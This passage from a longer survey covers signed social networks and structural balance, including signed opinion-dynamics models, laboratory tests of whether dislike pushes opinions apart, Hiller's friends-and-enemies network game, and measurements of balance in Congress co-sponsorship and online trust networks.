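Shrinate and Tripathy (2025), in *A Signed Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Arbitrary Network Topologies*, allowed one-way ties and let only some people be stubborn, meaning attached to their own starting opinion. They proved that opinions always converge. A closed group without stubborn members behaves as Xia and colleagues described. If even one member is stubborn, the starting opinions of the others in the group do not affect the outcome, which Shrinate and Tripathy compare to a veto in the UN Security Council. If player 1 is attached to the opinion 0.5 and an enemy is not stubborn, they end at 0.5 and −0.5 wherever the enemy began.

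Stubbornness can also preserve disagreement in an unbalanced group. If three mutual enemies have ties of equal strength and nobody is stubborn, their opinions all go to zero. If player 1 is attached to the opinion 1, with the same weight as each tie, their opinions end at 3/7, −1/7 and −1/7. Shrinate, Siddharth and Tripathy (2025), in *Topology-based Conditions for Multiconsensus under the Signed Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, looked for network conditions under which the model produces several subgroups that each agree internally.

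Shrinate and Tripathy ran their model on Bitcoin Alpha, a network of 3,783 traders who rated how far they trusted each other. Of the 24,186 ratings, 1,536 were negative. The network has 502 closed groups, but 497 of these are single traders and the other five contain only friendly ties. Shrinate and Tripathy changed the signs of three ties to create one closed group with two hostile camps and another that was unbalanced. They also chose who was stubborn and drew the starting opinions at random between 0 and 1. Some final opinions fell outside that range, as the theory allows. The simulation illustrates the theorems but cannot show how traders' opinions behave. The unaltered network does suggest that closed groups with two hostile camps, which the theorems require for a lasting split without stubbornness, may be uncommon in such networks.

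### Opposing an enemy or moving away

All these results assume that hostility means wanting the reverse of an enemy's opinion. Wankhede, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, assumed instead that people gain from distance itself. Suppose two enemies have private opinions of 1 and 0, and the hostile tie has a quarter of the weight of the private opinion. If each wants the reverse of the other's opinion, they end at 5/6 and −1/6, so their midpoint moves towards zero while the distance between them stays the same. If each wants distance, they end at 3/2 and −1/2, which doubles the distance between them and leaves their midpoint unchanged.

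Stronger hostility of this second kind would drive opinions apart without limit. Wankhede and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on extreme opinions, which represents limited resources such as money or time. Their game has one equilibrium when hostility is weak, and opinions reach it from any starting point, but when hostility is strong, two people's opinions can keep oscillating.

Unlike a model based on distance, the mirroring model also depends on which point of the scale counts as neutral. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reverse of 70 is 30 if the neutral point is 50, but 10 if it is 40.

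### Does dislike push opinions apart?

Both versions require people to react against those they dislike. Károly Takács, Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs tested this in two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). They distinguished between a large difference of opinion and personal dislike as possible causes of a shift away from another person's opinion.

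The first experiment tested how difference of opinion affects opinion change. Eighty-nine students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. In each of 617 exchanges, a student then saw one other person's opinion on an issue, with no other information about that person, and gave their own opinion again. On average, the further apart the two opinions were, the further participants moved towards the other person. The fitted curve predicts a shift of about 10 points towards someone 50 points away. Participants moved away mainly when the two opinions were very close and there was little room to move closer.

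The second experiment was meant to make participants dislike their partners. One hundred students had 850 paired interactions over a computer network. In 470 of these, participants first learned whether their partner studied a different subject, had defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player can gain at the other's expense) or had sent them a stigmatising message. The other 380 were a control. After seeing their partner's opinion, participants responded as follows.

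| Shift in opinion | Control | Disliking treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| None | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Away from the partner | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The difference in shifts away was too small to distinguish from chance. After the partners had also exchanged persuasive messages, 7.6% and 9.4% of participants in the two treatments had moved away, and more than half in each had moved closer.

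These results count against the distance version, which predicts that enemies move apart. They are a less direct test of Altafini's version, because a person who wants the reverse of an enemy's opinion moves away from the enemy only if the enemy is more extreme. If the enemy is closer to neutral, the person moves toward the enemy, because the enemy's opinion lies in the same direction as its reverse. Takács and colleagues did not separate these cases. Still, if dislike had led many participants to seek the reverse, shifts away should have been more common in the disliking treatment.

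The weakest part of the experiment is its manipulation of dislike. On a scale from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking), partners in the disliking treatment scored 56.6 on average, against 60.2 in the control, and only 26% of the ratings were below the midpoint. Takács and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the treatment created dislike or merely less liking. They reply that their procedure was strong enough to move about half of the participants towards their partner, but this shows only that the experiment could detect influence and is little evidence of how much hostility it produced. Better evidence is that participants who gave low ratings also moved towards their partners on average.

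Defenders of negative influence can also point to group identity. In earlier experiments, people moved away from the opinions of a group they did not belong to. Takács and colleagues object that these participants had also seen more extreme opinions from their own group, and may have been moving towards those. But their own experiments avoided mentioning groups, and the participants could assume that their partners were fellow students. Takács and colleagues acknowledge that group identity may be what triggers shifts away, and that anonymous contact through a computer may suppress the emotions that trigger them in face-to-face meetings.

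If people simply give less weight to those they dislike, the hostile ties in these models should be weak friendly ties or no ties at all. Private opinions could then keep people apart, but nobody would be pushed beyond the range of views people already held. Zhou and colleagues point out that many experiments with people support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but those experiments support the original version, which has no hostile ties.

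The experiments tell us less about games in which players gain by opposing an enemy. Participants knew that their payment did not depend on their answers, so they had nothing to gain by taking the other side. A state choosing a bloc, or a party choosing a position against a rival, may gain by doing so whether or not dislike changes anyone's opinion.

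## Players who choose their friends and enemies

A player who gains by opposing an enemy may also gain by choosing their enemies. In the games so far, the ties were given and players chose only sides or opinions, but several models let players choose the ties too. In Hiller's model, players want to take resources from one another, and groups of friends form even though no player cares about balance. In a second kind of model, players dislike unbalanced triangles by assumption.

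### Friends as a source of strength

In Hiller's *Friends and enemies* (2017), every player sends every other player either a friendly or a hostile proposal. Two players become friends if both proposals are friendly and enemies otherwise, so there are no neutral ties, and either player can make the pair enemies without the other's consent.

A player's strength $r_i$ is its intrinsic strength plus the intrinsic strengths of its friends. We first give every player an intrinsic strength of 1, so $r_i$ is the number of friends plus one.

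An earlier version, which Hiller (2011), in *Alliance Formation and Coercion in Networks*, set out, shows most plainly what strength is for. Each pair of players has a surplus of 1 to divide. Friends take half each, while the share of player i against an enemy j is

$$\frac{r_i^{\varphi}}{r_i^{\varphi} + r_j^{\varphi}} ,$$

where φ > 0 sets how much strength counts. With φ = 1, a player with three friends takes 4/5 of the surplus from an enemy who has none. With φ = 2 it takes 16/17.

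The 2017 version subtracts the equal half, so friends get 0 from each other and a player gets $f(r_i, r_j)$ from an enemy. This amount rises with the player's own strength and falls with the enemy's, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Each enemy also costs a player κ ≥ 0, and each hostile proposal costs its sender ε > 0. The payoff is

$$u_i = \sum_{j \text{ an enemy of } i} \big( f(r_i, r_j) - \kappa \big) \;-\; \varepsilon \times (\text{number of hostile proposals by } i) .$$

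A friend gives a player no direct benefit but makes it stronger against all its enemies. Hiller also assumes that if all the others attack one player, the attackers gain more than they lose by attacking.

### Why equals are friends and unequals are enemies

Hiller proves that in every Nash equilibrium, two players are friends exactly when they are equally strong. Either all players are friends, or they divide into groups, with friendly ties inside each group and hostile ties between groups. In each hostile pair, the stronger player sends the hostile proposal. When all players have the same intrinsic strength, a member's strength equals the size of its group, so no two groups can have the same size. The balanced six-player network from the earlier sections, with its two camps of three, could not be an equilibrium here, because its members would lower their own payoffs by starting fights that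 win them nothing.

The proof begins with two observations. First, two enemies never both send hostile proposals, since one is enough and the other wastes ε. Second, no player attacks another who is equally strong or stronger. The other player has already offered friendship, so by offering it too, the attacker would save the costs and have one more friend against its remaining enemies. Equally strong players are therefore friends.

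The rest of the proof relies on imitation, which a six-player network from the same paper illustrates. Players 1 and 2 are friends, and players 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all friends with one another. Players 3 and 4 are also friends with player 1 and attack player 2, while players 5 and 6 are friends with player 2 and attack player 1. The four attackers each have strength 5, and players 1 and 2 each have strength 4, so player 3 takes f(5, 4) from player 2.

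Now let player 3 copy player 5 by befriending player 2 and attacking player 1. Player 3 still has strength 5, but player 1 has lost a friend and drops to strength 3, so player 3 now takes f(5, 3), which is more than before. The strong do best by choosing the same victims, because the victim loses a friend each time another player joins the attack. Similar copying arguments show that the strongest players attack everybody weaker, and the same reasoning then applies to the players who remain.

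If victory gave the same payoff whatever the difference in strength, player 3 would gain nothing by copying. Hiller proves that the six-player network is then an equilibrium, although it is not balanced because players 3 and 5 are friends who disagree about player 1. The division into groups therefore depends on players gaining more from an enemy when it is weaker.

Two kinds of equilibrium exist for any number n of equal players. In the first, all players are friends, and no player can gain by attacking alone. A player who attacks one friend only matches that friend's strength, since each then has n − 1, and a player who attacks several friends is weaker than each of them. In the second, n − 1 friends attack the remaining player.

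### Five players: four against one, or three against two

In a five-player example, Hiller sets ε = 1 and κ = 0. The stronger of two enemies gains the amount below, and the weaker loses it.

| Strengths of the two enemies | Gain of the stronger |
|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 7 |
| 4 against 2, or 3 against 1 | 3 |
| 3 against 2 | 2 |
| 4 against 3, or 2 against 1 | 1 |

There are three kinds of equilibrium.

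| Division | Each member of the larger group | Each member of the smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All friends | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | −4 × 7 = −28 | −4 |
| 3 and 2 | 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 | −3 × 2 = −6 | −6 |

The division into three and two is only just stable. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 attack players 4 and 5. If player 1 befriended player 4, it would lose its net gain of 1 from that player. But its strength would rise to 4, which would raise its net gain from player 5 from 1 to 2. Its total payoff would stay at 2, so player 1 has no reason to switch.

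A joint move breaks this division. Players 1 and 2 can drop player 3 and take in player 4. Players 3 and 5 are then each alone, because player 3 still attacks player 5. Players 1 and 2 now get 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 each. Player 4's payoff rises from −6 to 5, since player 3 was already attacking it and so the deduction for that fight comes from player 3's payoff. Player 3's payoff falls from 2 to −11.

The same deviation works against any division whose smaller group has at least two members, and against divisions into more than two groups. All but one member of the largest group drop the remaining member and recruit somebody from the next largest group. Their own group keeps its size while their enemies become weaker. Universal friendship fails too, because four players can turn on the fifth. A strong Nash equilibrium, which no group of players can leave with a gain for every member, must therefore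 have one player opposed by all the others.

A strong Nash equilibrium need not exist. With f(4, 1) = 7, the four attackers get 6 each, and three of them would get only 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 each by turning on the fourth. If f(4, 1) is 4, the attackers get 3 each, so three of them would gain by turning on the fourth, and no equilibrium survives all joint moves. That betrayal would not last, because the betrayed player would do better to befriend the original victim. The division would then be three against two, and the three betrayers would get 2 each. The definition of strong Nash equilibrium does not take such replies into account.

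Fighting only moves payoffs between players and adds costs, so the total payoff is highest when all players are friends. Still, Hiller proves that moving from any equilibrium to a different one leaves at least one player worse off. In the example, peace would raise the victim's payoff by 28 and lower each of the four attackers' payoffs by 6.

### Weak balance

These equilibria may have more than two groups, whereas Harary's theorem allows at most two camps. They satisfy a weaker condition that the sociologist James Davis introduced in 1967. A signed graph is weakly balanced if its members can be divided into any number of groups, with every friendly tie inside a group and every hostile tie between groups. Davis kept the rule that a friend's enemy is an enemy but dropped the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Three mutual enemies are therefore weakly balanced, with each in a separate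 group.

The test for cycles also changes. In the University of Alberta's *Notes on Sentiments and Friendships*, the test is that no cycle contains exactly one hostile tie. This is sufficient if we put two members in the same group whenever a path of friendly ties joins them. A hostile tie inside a group would then complete such a path into a cycle with exactly one hostile tie, which the test rules out. The test is also necessary. If the groups exist, the friendly ties of such a cycle all stay in one group, so the hostile tie would have to lie inside that group, where no hostile ties are allowed.

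In a network where every pair has a tie, weak balance requires only that no triangle has exactly one hostile tie. Hiller's equilibria meet this condition because if player 1 is friends with players 2 and 3, all three are equally strong, so players 2 and 3 are friends too.

Two camps are the special case of weak balance with at most two groups. Five people can form seven weakly balanced patterns, from one group of five to five groups of one. In only three of these, the ones in the table above, are no two groups the same size. All three have at most two groups, so they are also balanced in Harary's sense, and a third group can appear among equal players only in a larger network.

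Whether it does depends on f. Suppose first that f is simply the difference in strength, and that there are three groups of sizes x < y < z. A member of the middle group who befriends somebody in the smallest group gives up y − x, but gains 1 against each of its x − 1 + z remaining enemies and saves the cost of one fight. Since z > y, the member always gains overall, so three groups cannot be an equilibrium. Hiller proves the same for any f close enough to linear, which includes the share formula when φ is small.

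When φ is very large, a player with even a slight advantage in strength wins almost the whole surplus. Groups of 1, 2 and 3 are still not an equilibrium, because a member of the pair can befriend the lone player and reach strength 3. That player gives up one victim but no longer loses to three enemies. With groups of 1, 2 and 4, the same move reaches only strength 3 against 4, so the player gives up a victim and gains almost nothing. Hiller finds that a division is an equilibrium in this case exactly when each group outnumbers all the smaller groups together. Three groups therefore require at least seven players, and any three players from different groups are mutual enemies.

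### Unequal players and neutral ties

The rule that friends are equally strong holds for any intrinsic strengths, but unequal players may form groups of equal size. *Essays on Network Formation Games* (Kim, 2021) analyzes the game with strong and weak players. If fighting takes many resources, universal friendship is an equilibrium. If it takes few and the types differ greatly, the strong unite and attack the weak. If it takes few and the types are similar, groups can mix strong and weak players, or the weak can unite and attack the strong if they are much more numerous. For example, four weak players of strength 1 together outweigh two strong ones of strength 1.5.

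Kim then adds neutral ties and requires that no pair of players can gain by jointly changing the tie between them. The network in which every tie is neutral is now an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, every strong player attacks every weak one, and players of the same type are neutral toward each other. This network is balanced, with the strong players in one camp and the weak players in the other.

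Neutral ties help the model match real conflicts. Hiller cites Jackson and Nei's finding that no multilateral war between 1823 and 2003 set fully allied coalitions of more than two countries against each other. In the basic model every coalition is fully allied, because friendship is free and nobody can be neutral. Hiller reports that when alliances are costly and neutrality is possible, some equilibria have coalitions that are not fully allied, and every triangle in these equilibria is still balanced.

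Evidence from schools is closer to the model. In a 2012 study by Huitsing and colleagues, which Hiller cites, children named as bullies by the same victims tended to like one another, and victims of the same bullies often did too. The study found no such balance between general liking and disliking. Hiller takes this as a sign that the motive to bully produces the balance, although children may also join in a friend's bullying out of loyalty.

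The players' resources can also vary. In Hiller's *Supplement to "Friends and enemies"* (2017), players produce goods and compete for the total, and under a simple condition all equilibria are again balanced. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) instead keeps friendships and enmities fixed and lets countries decide how to allocate their power.

### Players who care about triangles

In *Social Balance and Signed Network Formation Games* (Malekzadeh, Fazli and colleagues, 2011), a player's payoff is the number of balanced triangles it belongs to minus the number of unbalanced ones. On its turn, a player may reset all its ties, making each friendly, hostile or absent, without the other players' consent.

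Choosing friends and enemies is another form of the signed game. The choice divides everyone else into two sides, and a triangle containing the player is balanced exactly when its other two members are friends on the same side or enemies on opposite sides. The player's best reply is therefore the division with the least frustration. Malekzadeh and colleagues prove that finding this division is NP-hard, by a reduction from Max-Cut.

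An equilibrium, however, must be balanced if every pair has a tie. Take two players, u and v, who are both playing best responses, and let m be the number of other players. Let $A_u$ be u's payoff from triangles that leave out v, let $A_v$ be v's payoff from triangles that leave out u, and let T be the payoff from the triangles they share. If u befriended v and copied all its other ties, u would get $A_v$ from the first kind and m from the second, because every shared triangle would be balanced. The same holds for v, so

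$$A_u + T \geq A_v + m \quad \text{and} \quad A_v + T \geq A_u + m .$$

Adding the two gives T ≥ m, so all m shared triangles are balanced. Since this is true of every pair, the whole network is balanced.

Copying also lets play settle quickly. Malekzadeh and colleagues argue that each player should copy the ties of the player who moved just before it, or reverse them all if the two are enemies, so that the network is complete and at equilibrium after one round. This requires a rule for how indifferent players choose, because copying is always a best response but sometimes not the only one. A network without ties is also an equilibrium, because one player's ties alone cannot close a triangle.

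The game is less convincing as a description of people. In samples of 1,000 users from each of three online networks, users' payoffs were far below what their best responses would have earned. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that people lack the computing power to find their best responses. A simpler explanation is that a best response can require a tie to each of the other 999 users, which people have neither the time nor the desire to form.

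### Changing one tie at a time

Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2019), in *Signed Network Formation Games and Clustering Balance*, treat each pair of people as a single player that chooses the sign of their tie. Everybody has a tie to everybody else. The payoff again rewards balanced triangles, but a pair ignores anybody whom both dislike, since an enemy's enemy need not be a friend. A pair's best response is to become friends if they have more common friends than people they disagree on, and enemies if they have fewer. If the numbers are equal, they leave the tie unchanged.

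Every change lowers the number of triangles with exactly one hostile tie. That number cannot fall forever, so if pairs take turns at random, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. All weakly balanced networks are equilibria, and with up to five people they are the only ones.

With six people, play can stop before reaching balance. In an example from Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo, two pairs of friends are enemies of each other, and two mediators are friends with each other and with everybody else. Any two enemies have both mediators as common friends and disagree about each other's partners, so the count is 2 against 2. A mediator and a member of either pair also have two common friends and disagree about two people. Because these counts are equal, no relationship changes, even though each mediator has friends who are enemies.

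Such traps seem to be rare. For each group size from 3 to 25 people, at least 99.72% of 10,000 simulations starting from random signs ended in weak balance. When Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo made pairs count common enemies as a reason for friendship, a smaller share of simulations ended in two camps or universal friendship, though still at least 93.47%.

Under the stricter payoff, players can also get stuck in an unbalanced network. Suppose nine people form three groups of three friends, with hostile ties between groups, a case that Vaccario and colleagues describe. Any two enemies share four balanced triangles and three unbalanced ones, so neither gains by making peace. A person who could change all eight of their ties at once would befriend everyone in one rival group, raising their payoff in the game of Malekzadeh and colleagues from 10 to 16. Players with the same preferences thus reach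 balance when they can change all their ties together, but may not when they change one at a time.

Players who value future payoffs enough can gain by changing one tie at a time, without the power to change many at once. In van der Hoek, Kuijer and Wáng's *Who Should Be My Friends?* (2019), a randomly chosen player may change one tie per stage, which lowers that player's payoff by 1, and all players discount future payoffs. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size and a separate pair of friends, all hostile to one another. If a member of the pair befriends somebody in one group, as many triangles become balanced as unbalanced, so at first the player only loses 1. Afterwards, the rest of that group has a reason to befriend the newcomer too. A player who values the next stage half as much as the present one already gains by making the first change.

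Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that if players are patient enough, any plan of play that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another ends in balance with probability 1. The theorem does not show that self-interested players would settle on such a plan. The result for impatient players is about equilibria, which end in a network where no single change of tie raises any player's count of balanced triangles. That network may be unbalanced.

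In all three of these games, players are assumed to prefer balance, and the theorems concern whether they can satisfy that preference. Hiller's theorem explains more, because no triangle appears in the payoff, but it does not cover how players reach an equilibrium. In Hiller's equilibria, hostile ties are mutual, and the ties divide the players into groups as Davis's definition of weak balance requires. Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo place these equilibria outside weak balance because they consider the proposals, and two players never send each other hostile ones.

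## How close measured networks come to balance

Most of the results so far apply only to networks that are balanced, or that contain a balanced group whose members are tied more strongly to each other than to outsiders. Large real networks are almost never exactly balanced, so researchers measure how far they are from balance. The most detailed measurements are of the US Congress.

### Signs from co-sponsored bills

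Politicians have little time for surveys and good reasons to hide whom they oppose. Aref and Neal (2019), in *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration*, therefore inferred ties from the bills that members of Congress sponsor together. A raw count of shared bills is a poor measure of these ties, because almost every pair shares some, and very active members share many with everybody. The method compares each pair's count with the counts that would arise if members picked bills at random, with each member sponsoring about as many bills as in reality and each bill attracting about as many sponsors. It assigns a friendly tie to pairs with significantly more shared bills than this, a hostile tie to pairs with significantly fewer, and no tie to the rest.

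Earl Blumenauer and Sheila Jackson Lee, both Democrats, co-sponsored 242 of the same bills, but their tie counts as negative because two members as active as they were would have shared more by chance.

### The best division of Congress, 1979 to 2016

Aref and Neal computed the exact frustration index of each House and Senate in this period. The problem is NP-hard, but they could bound the answer from above and below. Dividing the members by party gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they solved an easier version that lets a member be partly in each camp. In all 38 networks, the lower bound was within one tie of the true value. The slowest case, the House of 2013, still took about 13.5 hours to compute.

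| Chamber, first year | Ties | Unsatisfied by the best division | Share | Larger camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1979 | 51,081 | 11,845 | 23% | 90 Democrats, 154 Republicans |
| House, 1995 | 62,154 | 6,539 | 11% | 23 Democrats, 230 Republicans |
| House, 2009 | 70,160 | 7,877 | 11% | 252 Democrats, 1 Republican |
| House, 2015 | 75,180 | 4,801 | 6% | 1 Democrat, 241 Republicans |
| Senate, 1979 | 2,275 | 541 | 24% | 26 Democrats, 33 Republicans |
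| Senate, 1995 | 2,324 | 220 | 9% | 4 Democrats, 50 Republicans |
| Senate, 2009 | 3,645 | 528 | 14% | 59 Democrats, 2 Republicans |
| Senate, 2015 | 3,698 | 86 | 2% | 1 Democrat, 53 Republicans |

Both chambers moved towards balance, with a setback around 2009. Even the House of 1979 was much closer to balance than a random network would be. If coin flips had set its signs, the best division would almost certainly have left more than 44% of the ties unsatisfied.

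The best division also came to match party lines more closely. In 1979, it put 103 House members in the camp where the other party was stronger, most of them Democrats grouped with the Republicans. In 2015, it put only 11 there. Aref and Neal found that the House passed a larger share of its bills when the larger camp was more partisan, while the size of the majority party's lead did not explain the share passed. The comparison covers only nineteen sessions, and the pattern did not hold in the Senate.

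The House looks more balanced when a tie requires more evidence. The test above accepts a tie if random sponsorship would produce a count that extreme less than 5% of the time. The House has about 99,000 pairs of members, so about 5,000 would get a tie even if everybody sponsored bills at random, and those ties would not follow any division. Aref and Neal (2021), in *Identifying hidden coalitions in the US House of Representatives*, used a much stricter test, which keeps the chance of even one false tie in the whole network to 1%. For the House of 1981, the stricter test reduced the number of ties from 49,364 to 4,954, and the share that the best division leaves unsatisfied from 21% to 6%. In the House of 2017, 221 of 31,936 ties were unsatisfied.

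The 2021 study also allowed more than two groups, as weak balance does. With three groups, the unsatisfied ties fell from 280 to 36 in 1981 and from 221 to 38 in 2017, and adding more groups reduced them little further. Some drop is expected because an extra group can't worsen the fit, but these drops are large. The third group had between 4 and 69 members, who were unusually successful at passing bills. They had 21 hostile ties for every friendly one, compared with fewer than 3 in the two large groups, and a quarter of their hostile ties were with their own party. Aref and Neal interpret this group as a faction that rejects partisanship. But a hostile tie here means only that two members share few bills, so some of these people may just have had unusual interests.

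The House networks have structural peculiarities that may artificially raise their measured balance, according to *Echo chamber effects in signed networks* (2024). The signs are also not independent. If members sponsor bills according to their place on a left-right scale, those at the same end will share many bills and those at opposite ends few, so the network will be close to balanced even if members never take their friends' enemies into account.

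### One quarrel, four verdicts

Researchers agree less about how balanced other networks are, partly because they have measured balance in different ways. Suppose Ann and Ben are enemies with six friends in common, and those friends have no ties to one another. One of the network's 13 ties is hostile. Vaccario and colleagues call this shape a link star and use it to show that two common measures can give conflicting results. We can add two more measures. Each equals 1 for a balanced network.

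| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of triangles that are positive | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Share of all cycles that are positive | 15 of 21 | 0.71 |
| Closed-walk index | 27.8 / 60.0 | 0.46 |
| Normalised frustration index | 1 − 2 × 1/13 | 0.85 |

Every triangle is negative because it includes the quarrel between Ann and Ben. The 15 other cycles go from Ann to Ben through one friend and back through another, so they contain only friendly ties. The frustration index is 1, because putting everybody on the same side leaves only the quarrel unsatisfied. The index is never more than half the number of ties, so we double it and divide by the number of ties to get a score between 0 and 1.

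The closed-walk index, due to Estrada and Benzi, counts round trips that may repeat members and ties. It subtracts the negative trips from the positive ones and divides by the number of all trips, giving a trip of length k the weight 1/k!. This has a convenient formula,

$$K = \frac{\sum_j e^{\lambda_j}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j}} ,$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the table of signs and the $\mu_j$ are those of the same table with every minus changed to a plus. Here the $\lambda_j$ are 3, 1, −4 and five zeros, and the $\mu_j$ are 4, −1, −3 and five zeros.

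A network's score also depends on how the measure is scaled. If Ann made a hundred new friends who knew nobody else, the normalised frustration index would rise from 0.85 to 0.98, even though the new ties lie on no cycle and so could not have been frustrated. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) avoids this by dividing the frustration index by the network's capacity for cycles. If we take that capacity to be the number of independent cycles, which is 6 with or without the new friends, the score stays at 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

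### What to compare a network with

A balance score means little without knowing what chance would produce. One standard comparison keeps all the ties and shuffles the signs among them. In the example, the single hostile tie would land on the Ann–Ben tie one time in 13 and make six triangles negative. On any other tie, it would make only one negative. The shuffled networks therefore average 18/13, or about 1.4, negative triangles. The real network has 6, so it looks much less balanced than chance would produce.

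Another comparison also keeps the number of hostile ties each person has. Ann and Ben have one each and the friends have none, so the hostile tie can only be between Ann and Ben, as it is in the real network. We would expect six negative triangles and we find six, so the network is exactly as balanced as this comparison would lead us to expect.

The choice of baseline can determine whether triangles of three enemies seem too common or too rare. Suppose a tenth of all ties are hostile, but half of the ties among a few quarrelsome members are. If 1 in 20 of the triangles among those members are all hostile, that is fifty times the 1 in 1,000 expected if everybody had the same share of hostile ties, but less than half of the 1 in 8 expected when we allow for how quarrelsome these members are. An excess of such triangles suggests weak balance, with several mutually hostile groups, while a shortage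 suggests the two camps of Harary's theorem.

### Trust and distrust online

The largest signed networks come from websites. In *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010), Leskovec and colleagues describe three. Users of the review site Epinions mark each other as trusted or distrusted, users of the technology site Slashdot name friends and foes, and Wikipedia editors vote for or against candidates for administrator.

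In 2011, Facchetti, Iacono and Altafini estimated the frustration index of these three networks and found them close to balance, with well over half of the members perfectly balanced. *Evaluating balance on social networks from their simple cycles* (2016) contrasts this finding with *Are Social Networks Really Balanced?* (2014), in which Estrada and Benzi reached the opposite conclusion and attributed a "global lack of balance" to many negative cycles. Both can be right because a few badly placed ties can make a great many cycles negative, as Ann and Ben's quarrel shows.

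A network can also score as nearly balanced on the frustration index simply because most of its ties are friendly. About 83% of ties on Epinions are friendly, so putting all its users in one camp already gives a normalised score of at least 0.66. The same division gives 0.53 on Slashdot and 0.83 on Bitcoin Alpha, the traders' network discussed earlier. A high score on these sites may therefore reflect general friendliness and is weak evidence of two camps.

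Tests on triangles at first favoured weak balance. When Leskovec and colleagues shuffled the signs, they found that triangles with exactly one hostile tie were rarer than expected by chance on Epinions and Wikipedia, while triangles of three enemies were more common. In *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, Hao and Kovács (2023) showed that this test is unreliable by building a network of 3,000 people in two perfect camps, which the test did not identify as balanced. The test fails because some people have far more hostile ties than others. Hao and Kovács then used a comparison that keeps both the ties and each person's expected numbers of friends and enemies. With this comparison, triangles of three enemies were also rarer than chance on Epinions, Slashdot and Bitcoin Alpha and in a small network of House members. Cycles of four people largely followed the same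 pattern, except that all-hostile cycles were not more common than chance.

*Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (2023) independently introduced essentially the same comparison and also found support for two-camp balance in social networks, though not in biological ones. Seemingly minor choices of method can still change the results. Leskovec's team and Hao and Kovács both shuffled the signs on Slashdot but disagreed about two of the four types of triangle. Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the triangles were counted. When two users have marked each other, Leskovec's team treats the two marks as separate ties and so counts the same triangle several times. This gives 1,508,105 triangles, compared with 579,565 when the two ties are merged into one.

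These tests also address a different question from our theorems. They show that balanced triangles are more common than expected by chance, but many triangles can still be unbalanced. And when most pairs have no tie, even a network with no unbalanced triangles can have longer unbalanced cycles.

### Alliances and rivalries

In signed networks of states, researchers usually take friendly ties from records of formal alliances and hostile ties from records of military disputes or long-term rivalries. The choice of record matters because a brief confrontation and a decades-long rivalry are different kinds of hostility. Greece and Turkey are NATO allies with a long history of disputes, so the sign of their tie depends on which record researchers use. Most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor a conflict, and studies differ over whether to treat those pairs as neutral or ignore them.

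Vaccario and colleagues report that the network of states is closer to balance than the same network with its signs shuffled. But studies over long periods find no steady movement towards balance, and support for the theory varies greatly between historical periods. The evidence is better that a state's relation with one country depends on its relations with a third. Across the fields they review, from friendships to financial markets, Vaccario and colleagues judge the evidence strongest for triads and weakest for whole systems.

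We therefore cannot safely assume that other periods were as close to balance as Europe in the 1930s, whose near-balance we inferred from Portugal's place in Axelrod and Bennett's model. The model's ties were also composite scores that included past conflicts, religion and type of government, so they are not directly comparable with ties taken from records of alliances and disputes.

### Searching for balanced groups

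However, a network need not be balanced as a whole if it contains a suitable core. In the stricter House data for 2017, removing one member from each of the 221 unsatisfied ties leaves at least 227 of the 448 members, and all the ties among them fit two camps.

For larger networks, *Finding large balanced subgraphs in signed networks* (Ordozgoiti, Matakos and Gionis, 2020) presents a fast search for a large balanced group of members. The search uses the signed Laplacian, a table with each member's number of ties on the diagonal and the reversed signs of the ties elsewhere. In a connected network, the table's smallest eigenvalue is zero exactly when the network is balanced. Altafini's opinion model uses the same table, and there this eigenvalue is the rate at which the longest-lasting split fades. The search removes the members whose absence should lower the eigenvalue most, until the remaining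 network is balanced. It then readmits any removed member who fits one of the camps.

| Network | Members | Largest group found | Ties in the group | All ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House members' mentions of one another | 219 | 208 | 452 | 521 |
| Bitcoin OTC traders | about 5,000 | 4,208 | 10,158 | about 21,000 |
| Italian referendum, Twitter | 10,884 | 8,944 | 166,243 | about 251,000 |
| Slashdot | about 82,000 | 42,205 | 96,460 | about 500,000 |
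| Epinions | about 131,000 | 62,010 | 169,894 | about 711,000 |

The groups are large, and larger ones may exist, since the search does not guarantee finding the largest. But a large balanced group can be easy to find in a sparse network. On Slashdot, members of the group have on average fewer than 5 ties within it, compared with 12 in the whole network. An older method found a Slashdot group of 16,389 members with only 17,867 ties, barely more than the 16,388 needed to connect them. Such a group has so few cycles that it comes close to what Cartwright and Harary called vacuous balance. In another test, Ordozgoiti and colleagues assigned balanced signs to the ties among half of Slashdot's users and random signs to all other ties. Their search found a balanced group of 65,963 users, about 25,000 more than they had planted.

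The referendum network is balanced partly by construction. Its makers classified each user as for, against or undetermined, and made a tie hostile if one user was for and the other against. All other ties, including every tie to an undetermined user, are friendly. The 6,647 users with a known stance therefore fit two camps perfectly, whatever they wrote to one another.

Bonchi, Galimberti and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Polarized Communities in Signed Networks*, looked for intense conflict instead of size, and accepted imperfect balance. They sought the two groups with the highest ratio of satisfied minus unsatisfied ties to members. Apart from a factor of two, this ratio is the average payoff that members would get from one another in the signed game with ties of strength 1. In the network of House members, they found groups of 34 and 37. Over 98% of ties inside the groups were friendly,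 and 78% of ties between them were hostile. In the referendum network, they found 27 supporters facing 1,558 users who were mostly opponents. In all the larger networks, the groups made up less than a fifth of the members.

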